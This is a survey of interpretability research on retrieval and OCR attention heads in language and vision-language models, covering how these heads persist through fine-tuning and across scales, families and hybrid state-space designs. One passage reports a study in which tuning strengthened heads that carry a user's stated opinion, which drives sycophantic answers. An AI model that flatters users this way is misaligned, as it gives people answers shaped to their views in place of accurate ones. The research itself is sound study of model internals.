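Two studies disagree about whether vision-language models read text in images with the same heads that copy text from a prompt. Both use the term OCR (optical character recognition) heads for heads that attend to the part of the image showing the text the model is writing. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) found little overlap between OCR heads and the heads that copy from a prompt, and call the two groups clearly distinct (*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*). Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that most of the top heads were the same in both groups (*From Retrieval to Recognition*).

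| | Baek and colleagues | Huangfu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B | Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-2B |
| Image task | Find a passkey or sentence in pictures of text | Transcribe all the text, tables or formulas |
| Heads compared | All scoring above 0.1 | Top 20 |
| Reported overlap | Jaccard index of 0.35 and 0.13 | 13 to 17 of 20 in Qwen2-VL, 13 to 15 in Qwen3-VL |

Part of the disagreement comes from how each study reports overlap. Two lists of 20 that share 13 to 17 heads have a Jaccard index between 0.48 and 0.74. Baek and colleagues' OCR lists were on average 91% longer than their retrieval lists. At that ratio, the index can't exceed 0.52, even if every retrieval head is also an OCR head. If the ratio holds for Qwen2-VL-7B, its index of 0.35 means about three quarters of its retrieval heads are also OCR heads, which is close to the 2026 result. For InternVL2-8B,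 the same calculation gives only about a third, and Huangfu and colleagues tested no model from that family.

List length can't fully explain the difference between the sets of heads. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the sets of heads scoring above 0.5 on each measure had a Jaccard index of only 0.08, so the *strongest* heads seem to differ. Switching heads off also suggests this, as the table shows with F1 scores for that model with 20 heads off.

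| Heads switched off | Questions about document images | Questions about text passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 58.0 |
| OCR heads | 59.7 | 56.8 |
| Retrieval heads | 67.1 | 36.4 |
| Random heads | 75.1 | 57.3 |

The retrieval heads mattered for both text and images, but the OCR heads mattered only for images. In the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, the OCR heads mattered for text too. Removing the top 20 OCR heads cut recall on a text-only needle test from 0.91 to between 0.25 and 0.40, and removing the top 20 retrieval heads raised the error rate in transcribing text from 0.11 to 0.62.

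Model size and the number of heads removed may account for this difference. Twenty heads are 6% of Qwen2-VL-2B's 336 heads and a smaller share of a larger model's. In Qwen3-VL-2B, which has 448 heads, removing the top 20 OCR heads didn't affect text retrieval. Removing 27 cut recall from 1.00 to 0.41 when the heads were selected on tables and to 0.34 when they were selected on formulas, but only to 0.97 when they were selected on running text. Baek and colleagues removed at most 20, so the effect they found on text passages could also be small because they removed too few heads.

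Huangfu and colleagues provide further evidence that the shared heads copy. They made pairs of images that differed in one character, held the heads' attention fixed, and replaced only the value vectors at that character's position with those from the other image. For text, this moved the model's logits towards the other character by 4.5, compared with 0.7 for random heads from the same layers.

Qwen models seem to reuse many text-copying heads for reading images, while the evidence for separate heads is strongest in InternVL2-8B. The differences could come from the model or from the task, since finding one passkey requires a search and transcribing a whole page does not. Running both image tasks on one model, with lists of equal length, would show which.

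### Choosing detection prompts

Detection prompts should require the same kind of retrieval as the task the heads are meant to explain. If a chat model will quote clauses from contracts, a needle test with verbatim answers is a reasonable start. If it will cite document numbers, the experimenter also needs to score attention to the supporting passage. If it reasons before answering, the scoring has to include the steps in the reasoning trace where it looks things up. For scanned documents, the needle should be in an image.

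When a model will perform several of these tasks, it is better to score heads separately on each kind of prompt, because an average over all prompts can hide a head that one task depends on. The experimenter can then switch off each task's list of high-scoring heads and test the model on held-out prompts from every task. The heads on a list are specialised if switching them off damages only the task they were selected for, and are better candidates for a general set if it damages several.

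Differences between tasks' head lists mean little without a baseline, because Zhang and colleagues found that about a fifth of a list can change when only the sample of questions changes. Each task therefore needs at least two independent samples, so that the overlap between tasks can be compared with the overlap between samples of the same task. The lists should all have the same length. A list of 20 heads is probably too short to support a claim that a model can't retrieve without certain heads. In the step-by-step data from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a list needed 100 heads to include nearly every head that was copying at a given moment.

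## How head sets compare across training stages, scales and model families

An attention head's number is only its place in the weight matrices. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their query, key, value and output weights, doesn't change what the model computes, because the layer sums its heads' outputs. With grouped-query attention, query heads can be swapped within their group, and whole groups can be swapped with each other. There is therefore no reason to expect two training runs that start from different random weights to put the same kind of head at the same number. Trott makes this point in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* about a claim that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 handle noun phrases. Even if the claim is true of one model, it gives no reason to look at those two numbers in another.

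Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights and usually changes them too little for heads to swap roles. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a model on different datasets and found that matching heads by number still worked well between the copies.

### Which correlations mean something

Wu and colleagues compared retrieval scores head by head. The correlation was above 0.8 between a base model and its descendants, which included chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-14B, a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, and Mixtral, which its developers presumably built from Mistral-7B. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, which they attributed to different pretraining recipes.

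The high correlations between base and fine-tuned models are informative because fine-tuning could have changed what each head does. The low correlations between model families would appear even if their heads did the same things, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. For example, suppose a layer has four heads with retrieval scores of 0.9, 0, 0 and 0. Moving the first head to third place changes the scores to 0, 0, 0.9 and 0. The layer still computes the same thing, but the two sets of scores have a correlation of −0.33. A correlation near zero between Llama and Mistral is therefore not evidence that they retrieve text differently.

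Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation in scores unexplained, so heads can enter or leave a list based on a fixed cut-off during fine-tuning. Those just above the cut-off are the most likely to drop out.

Comparing heads across separately trained models requires a method that ignores head numbers, such as pairing heads by behaviour. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained each of 26 small GPT-style designs many times, changing only the random seed. For every head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention patterns on 100 prompts. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity of the best matches was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads generally matched well in early and late layers but not in middle layers.

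The 0.70 probably overstates how well the heads match, because the method takes the best of eight candidates, allows several heads to be matched to the same partner, and ignores the heads' outputs. Similarity also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and retrieval tests use thousands. Larger models may match better, since these have at most 124 million parameters, and training with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps weights from growing too large, made the heads considerably more consistent. Until someone checks, it isn't safe to assume that every middle-layer retrieval head in one model has a counterpart in another.

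### What fine-tuning keeps

Newer work mostly supports Wu and colleagues' finding that descendants keep their parents' retrieval heads. Wang, Li and colleagues compared 18 checkpoints, including language models, models that also accept images, and models that add sound and video. They scored parents and descendants on the same two text retrieval tasks. Every descendant's ranking of heads correlated strongly with its parent's, and for the SALMONN models, which handle audio and video, the rank correlation with their vision-language parents was at least 0.97. Rank correlation weights the many low-scoring heads as heavily as the few that matter, so it could hide changes among the top heads.

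The model also still relies on the high-scoring heads after this training. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, switching off the top 5% of heads reduced accuracy at reporting spoken six-digit numbers from 98.3% to zero. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers reduced it only to 96.9%.

Chen and colleagues repeated their study of sycophancy on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, matching the prompt wording to that used for the instruction-tuned version. The heads that retrieve answers had nearly the same effects in both. The heads that carry the user's stated opinion were already present in the base model, but tuning strengthened them, raising the average effect of the ten strongest from 0.051 to 0.116 on the researchers' normalised scale. The study used multiple-choice exam questions rather than questions about a document, so it supports Wu and colleagues only indirectly. Bajaj and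 colleagues' induction scores also barely differed between base and instruction-tuned models, though the scale of those scores is hard to explain.

Heads that identify the task seem to change more. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) studied function-vector heads and found that post-training didn't appear to alter those that identify a task from examples. But the heads that respond only to instructions were several layers deeper than the example heads in base models, and at almost the same depth in post-trained ones.

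Training on long written-out reasoning may change the set of heads even more. *Thinking Sparks!* fine-tuned a small Qwen model on solutions to mathematics problems and reconstructed its circuit every 100 steps. Many heads in the middle and late layers joined the circuit, and most of them were still in it at the end. Llama-3.2 showed the same trend. The effect also depends on the training method. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reinforcement learning kept more of the original circuit's heads than it removed in most of the 36 layers. Supervised fine-tuning removed heads in every layer, especially from the middle onwards.

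These findings don't contradict the stable retrieval scores. A circuit is a list of heads that pass some test of importance for a task, and a head can join or leave the list without changing where it attends. Still, the chat models Wu and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024, before developers trained most models to reason at length. Anyone carrying a head list from a base model to a current reasoning model should rerun the detector on both.

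### When retrieval heads appear

Retrieval heads exist before a model is trained on long texts. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch, first on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then on 8 billion tokens in sequences of 262,144. They built three versions that divided the same attention weights among heads differently, and counted the heads that scored at least 0.1 on Wu and colleagues' measure. The counts below are averages over three runs.

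| Numbers per head | Retrieval heads after short-text training | After long-text training | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

Nearly every head on the first list was still on the second. The researchers had to rescale the first models' attention, without retraining, to make them usable on long inputs, so the counts in the two columns come from slightly different conditions. The near-complete overlap is more convincing because it held despite this difference.

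Bayram used a detector to count retrieval heads in 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, spanning 84 billion to 3.9 trillion training tokens. The count was about 100 until roughly 2 trillion tokens. It then rose about 3.5-fold and stayed between 300 and 449, apart from a brief fall to 112 at around 2.9 trillion.

Bayram describes this as retrieval heads crystallising late in training, and says they are absent at the start. The checkpoints don't show that absence, because the earliest already has about 100 retrieval heads. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form within the first few billion tokens, so by 84 billion tokens much of the relevant development may be over.

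A bigger problem is that the same paper reports only 87 retrieval heads in the finished model, or 8.5% of all heads. A plateau of 300 to 449 would be 29% to 44%. Bayram notes that counts vary with prompt length and threshold, but in the paper's other runs OLMo-2's count stayed between 81 and 95. The checkpoints come from the first stage of training, and later training could have reduced the count. But it would have had to remove at least 70% of the heads on the list, and other kinds of further training have left such lists largely intact.

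The two results can't be reconciled on the evidence in the paper. The early checkpoints, with about 100 heads, oddly resemble the finished model more than the late ones do. A difference in how the checkpoint runs were set up would explain this. So would a change in attention that has little to do with copying, since a head gets credit under the argmax score for attending anywhere in the needle. Running the last checkpoint and the finished model on identical prompts, with a score that requires copying as well as attention, would narrow down the cause. Until then, the sudden rise is weak evidence about when models learn to retrieve.

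### Depth in larger models

Induction heads occur earlier, relative to total depth, in larger models. They are in the last layer of a two-layer model, but mostly in the first half of Olsson and colleagues' 24- and 40-layer models. The induction circuit needs only two layers, so a deep model can complete it early and use the result in later layers.

Retrieval heads show a less clear pattern. The table gives the depth of the heads that rank highest on Gema and colleagues' LOCOS score.

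| Model | Layers | Where the top LOCOS heads are |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Late; the top ten are in layers 29 to 34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | Late |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | Late |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | Spread more widely, with several in layer 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | Late, mostly layers 35 to 60 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 64 | Spread more widely |

Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the smallest and largest Qwen models look alike and the two 32-billion-parameter models differ. LOCOS counts only direct writes to the output, so it favours late heads, which may produce part of the pattern. In Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, Wu and colleagues' literal-copy score also favoured late layers but picked out some heads in early and middle layers too. Gema and colleagues' tuned-lens and patching checks support the finding of late heads in three of the six models.

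Detectors that remove heads and measure the damage find heads closer to the middle of the model. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mainly to heads in layers 16 and 17 of 32. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) found the most important heads in the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B clustered in layers 8 to 10 of 16, which is nearly the same relative depth. Both studies had the model look up the value for a key in a short list of key-value pairs, whereas NoLiMa's questions may need more processing before the model can write the answer. Depth should therefore be compared across models only when the detector and task are the same.

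### Share of heads by model

Bayram made the cleanest comparison of head shares by giving four base models identical passages. The prompts were 1,024 to 8,192 tokens long, with the passphrase at five depths, and the models ran with 8-bit weights. A head counted if its argmax score was above 0.1.

| Model | Heads in total | Shared keys and values? | Retrieval heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | No | 42 | 4.1% |
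| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | Yes | 47 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | Yes | 59 | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,024 | No | 87 | 8.5% |

The gap between the two Llama models is too small to interpret, since Llama-2's count varied from 33 to 42 between random seeds. The gap between Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 is much larger than that variation. Sharing keys and values doesn't explain it, because models with and without sharing appear at both ends of the table. The base setting of their rotary position encoding, which controls how slowly the encoding rotates, doesn't explain it either, because it is 500,000 in both models. Differences in training data or tokenizer could explain the gap, but four models are too few to separate these possibilities.

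Larger models have more retrieval heads, though not necessarily a larger share. In Bayram's later runs, 62 of Qwen2.5-7B's 784 heads (7.9%) were classed as retrieval heads, compared with 101 of Qwen2.5-14B's 1,920 (5.3%). Wu and colleagues found 3% to 6% in models with 6 to 34 billion parameters, but they used a stricter score, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

The share of heads that are retrieval heads also depends on whether the designers divided the attention weights into many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. Tokui and colleagues' three versions had the same total size of attention weights, but had 96, 48 and 24 heads in the layers that can attend to the whole text. After long-text training, all three had between six and nine retrieval heads, so the share was about 7% in the version with 96 heads, 17% in the one with 48 and 26% in the one with 24.

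The versions with wider heads also did better on RULER, a benchmark made up largely of needle tests, with average scores of 31, 35 and 41, though scores overlapped across the three runs of each version. At 3 billion parameters, the version with the widest heads scored 51 and the one with the narrowest scored 36, but each result comes from a single run. A low share of retrieval heads may therefore mean only that a model has many narrow heads, not that it is more specialised. Bayram's four models all use heads 128 numbers wide, so differences in head width do not complicate the comparison in the table above.

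### Three models reading company filings

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (ICML 2026), Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues compared model families without matching individual heads. They built eight fact-extraction tasks from 10-K filings, the annual reports that companies submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and ran them on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task and model, they ranked heads by how much attention each directs from the question to the relevant passage. They then switched off the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight.

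Within a model, disabling the heads selected for one task usually hurt performance on the others too, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that two question-answering tasks share most of their heads.

The researchers tested whether removing the heads selected for a given task does unusual damage in the same cases across models. It mostly does not. After they controlled for the number of heads removed, the R² between pairs of models (the share of variation in one model that the other predicts) was only 0.02 to 0.15. Models agreed more on which tasks collapse easily when heads are missing, with an R² of 0.18 to 0.59. The researchers conclude that different models extract facts with different populations of heads but are vulnerable on the same tasks.

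The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. If the heads for every task do similar damage within a model, as the broad transfer suggests, the eight head sets have little real variation for another model's results to predict. R² would then be low even if all three models worked in the same way. Also, if each comparison uses only eight tasks, R² has to reach about 0.5 to pass the usual significance test, and only the upper end of the second range does.

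The models may also be vulnerable on the same tasks simply because some facts are harder to extract than others, and any damage to a model will first break the tasks it could barely do. Comparing the vulnerable tasks with those on which the intact models are least confident would test this.

Anand and colleagues also used activation patching. Patching in clean outputs from the selected heads recovered much, and sometimes nearly all, of the log-probability that the answer had lost to ablation. Patching in outputs from the lowest-ranked heads, random heads or unselected heads in the same layers did not. The same-layer control rules out depth as the explanation. The strength of the evidence from recovery depends on which outputs the ablation had removed, since putting exactly those outputs back would restore the answer by construction.

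For a new model, it makes sense to detect the heads again but reuse existing tasks. Questions that exposed a weakness in one model family are a good place to start with another.

### Retrieval in state-space and hybrid models

State-space models such as Mamba compress the text so far into a fixed-size state, which they update with each new token, instead of keeping keys and values for every earlier token. Linear attention, a related design, does the same. Both need relatively little compute and memory on long inputs, but they are weak at exact recall. Hybrid models therefore combine many such layers with a few layers of ordinary attention.

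Bick and colleagues found the same two-step procedure in both kinds of model. A gather head collects the contents of a segment, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, at the segment's last token. A later aggregate head attends to those last tokens and retrieves the contents of the relevant segment. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 16.22 gathers and head 17.24 aggregates. With 20 keys and values in the prompt, the model returned the right value 85.6% of the time, compared with 76% without head 16.22 and 62% without head 17.24.

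The paper's most striking result is that removing either head reduced accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions from 66% to about 25%, which is chance. This needs care because the researchers had already removed every layer after the 17th and all the other heads in the last two remaining layers, so nothing could compensate. In the complete model, turning off ten retrieval heads reduced MMLU accuracy from 68.1% to 61.9%, and turning off 20 reduced it to 38.1%.

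State-space models spread the job over more, weaker heads. Switching off 30 of them in Llamba-8B, a state-space model distilled from Llama, lowered MMLU accuracy only from 60.7% to 58.1%. Hybrids hand the second step to their attention layers. In Zamba2-7B, disabling the last position's attention in a handful of heads cut MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on tests of general knowledge stayed near 70%. (The paper lists nine heads in one place and mentions six in another.)

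*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* ranked the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B by removing them one at a time, kept the 20 most important as ordinary attention, and converted the other 492 into state-space heads. In the resulting hybrid, retrieval depended heavily on 11 of the 20 attention heads and only five of the 492 state-space heads. Those five are still nearly a third of the 16 important heads, so the state-space heads play some part in retrieval.

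Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, claim that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. When they switched off all attention in two RecurrentGemma models and in Jamba-Mini-1.6, accuracy on a needle test fell to zero, and repeating the whole prompt didn't help. They also report near-perfect retrieval with about 15% of attention heads active, or five of the 32 in each of Jamba's attention layers, but this is inconsistent with their description of Jamba's accuracy dropping to zero with six heads active per layer.

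Losing all retrieval when ordinary attention is removed shows that it is necessary, but *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) found that it is not sufficient in two recent hybrid families, Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. The models read a dictionary of eight entries such as "mango=wood" and answered a question about one of them. Removing only the first linear-attention layer reduced accuracy to 5% or less, with every ordinary attention layer intact.

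A later group of linear-attention layers determines what the attention heads look for. The researchers ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, for example about "banana" and "ginger". They then copied that group's output at the last position of the banana prompt into the ginger prompt. Qwen3.5-9B then gave the value for "banana" in 99% of cases, and its next attention layer shifted its attention to the banana entry. Doing the same with any other group of linear-attention layers had no effect. These layers supply the query, in the terms used for ordinary transformers, but a head-level score would detect only the attention head that reads the entry.

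The table shows how this changes with size across six Qwen3.5 models. The middle column gives accuracy after the researchers removed the layers that supply the query. The last column gives how often the model gave the other question's answer after they transplanted those layers' output.

| Model | Accuracy with the layers removed | Answers redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 41% | 100% |
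| Qwen3.5-4B | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34% | 75% |

In models with up to 9 billion parameters, one group of layers steers three attention layers. In the two largest models, several groups each steer their own attention layers, and no single group can redirect the answer. Dense models with 4 billion or more parameters barely need the layers that normally control what they retrieve, so ablation alone would have revealed almost nothing in the 27-billion-parameter model. The model in the last row doesn't follow this trend. It uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, which may affect redundancy more than its total size does, but one model isn't enough to show this.

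The study also provides the most direct evidence that separately trained families can share a mechanism. Zeng and colleagues replaced the query-supplying layers of the smallest Granite model they studied with those of Qwen3.5-0.8B, using a fitted linear map to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when they removed the layers without replacing them and 24% when they replaced them with a linear map alone. The reverse swap also worked. Between the larger models, the swap worked in only one direction. Qwen's layers in Granite reached 94% accuracy, but Granite's layers in Qwen reached 46%, compared with 75% for the intact model cut off at the same depth. This kind of test doesn't depend on how the components are numbered. However, the prompts were short, and the researchers moved groups of layers, not individual attention heads.

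Fine-tuning may be riskier in hybrid models, because so few of their layers can look up exact text. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that training on written-out reasoning can break their long-range recall, and proposes restoring the weights of selected layers. To choose layers in a model with ordinary attention throughout, it zeroes the query and key matrices of one layer at a time, which makes that layer's attention uniform, and ranks the layers by how much recall drops. Percentages of heads in a hybrid should be based only on the ordinary attention heads, because the other layers have no attention weights to score.

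### Sizes and models without data

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gema and colleagues studied models of up to 32 billion and Wu and colleagues up to 34 billion, while Zhang and colleagues detected question-focused heads in models of 3 to 70 billion. There is less evidence for particular comparisons. Wu and colleagues' largest pair of base and chat models has 14 billion parameters, the three models in the SEC study have at most 8 billion, and the only long record of retrieval heads during pretraining comes from a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

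None of these studies covers the largest open models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters and usually activate only a small part of them for each token. The closest model studied, in both size and design, is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is also the one that departed from its family's trend.

Only the developers of closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini can apply these methods to them, because every method here needs the model's weights or internal activations, and a public interface returns only text and sometimes token probabilities. For example, a 2023 study by Lieberum and colleagues found heads used for multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind never released. Bick and colleagues built on that study and described similar heads, which they call gather and aggregate heads.
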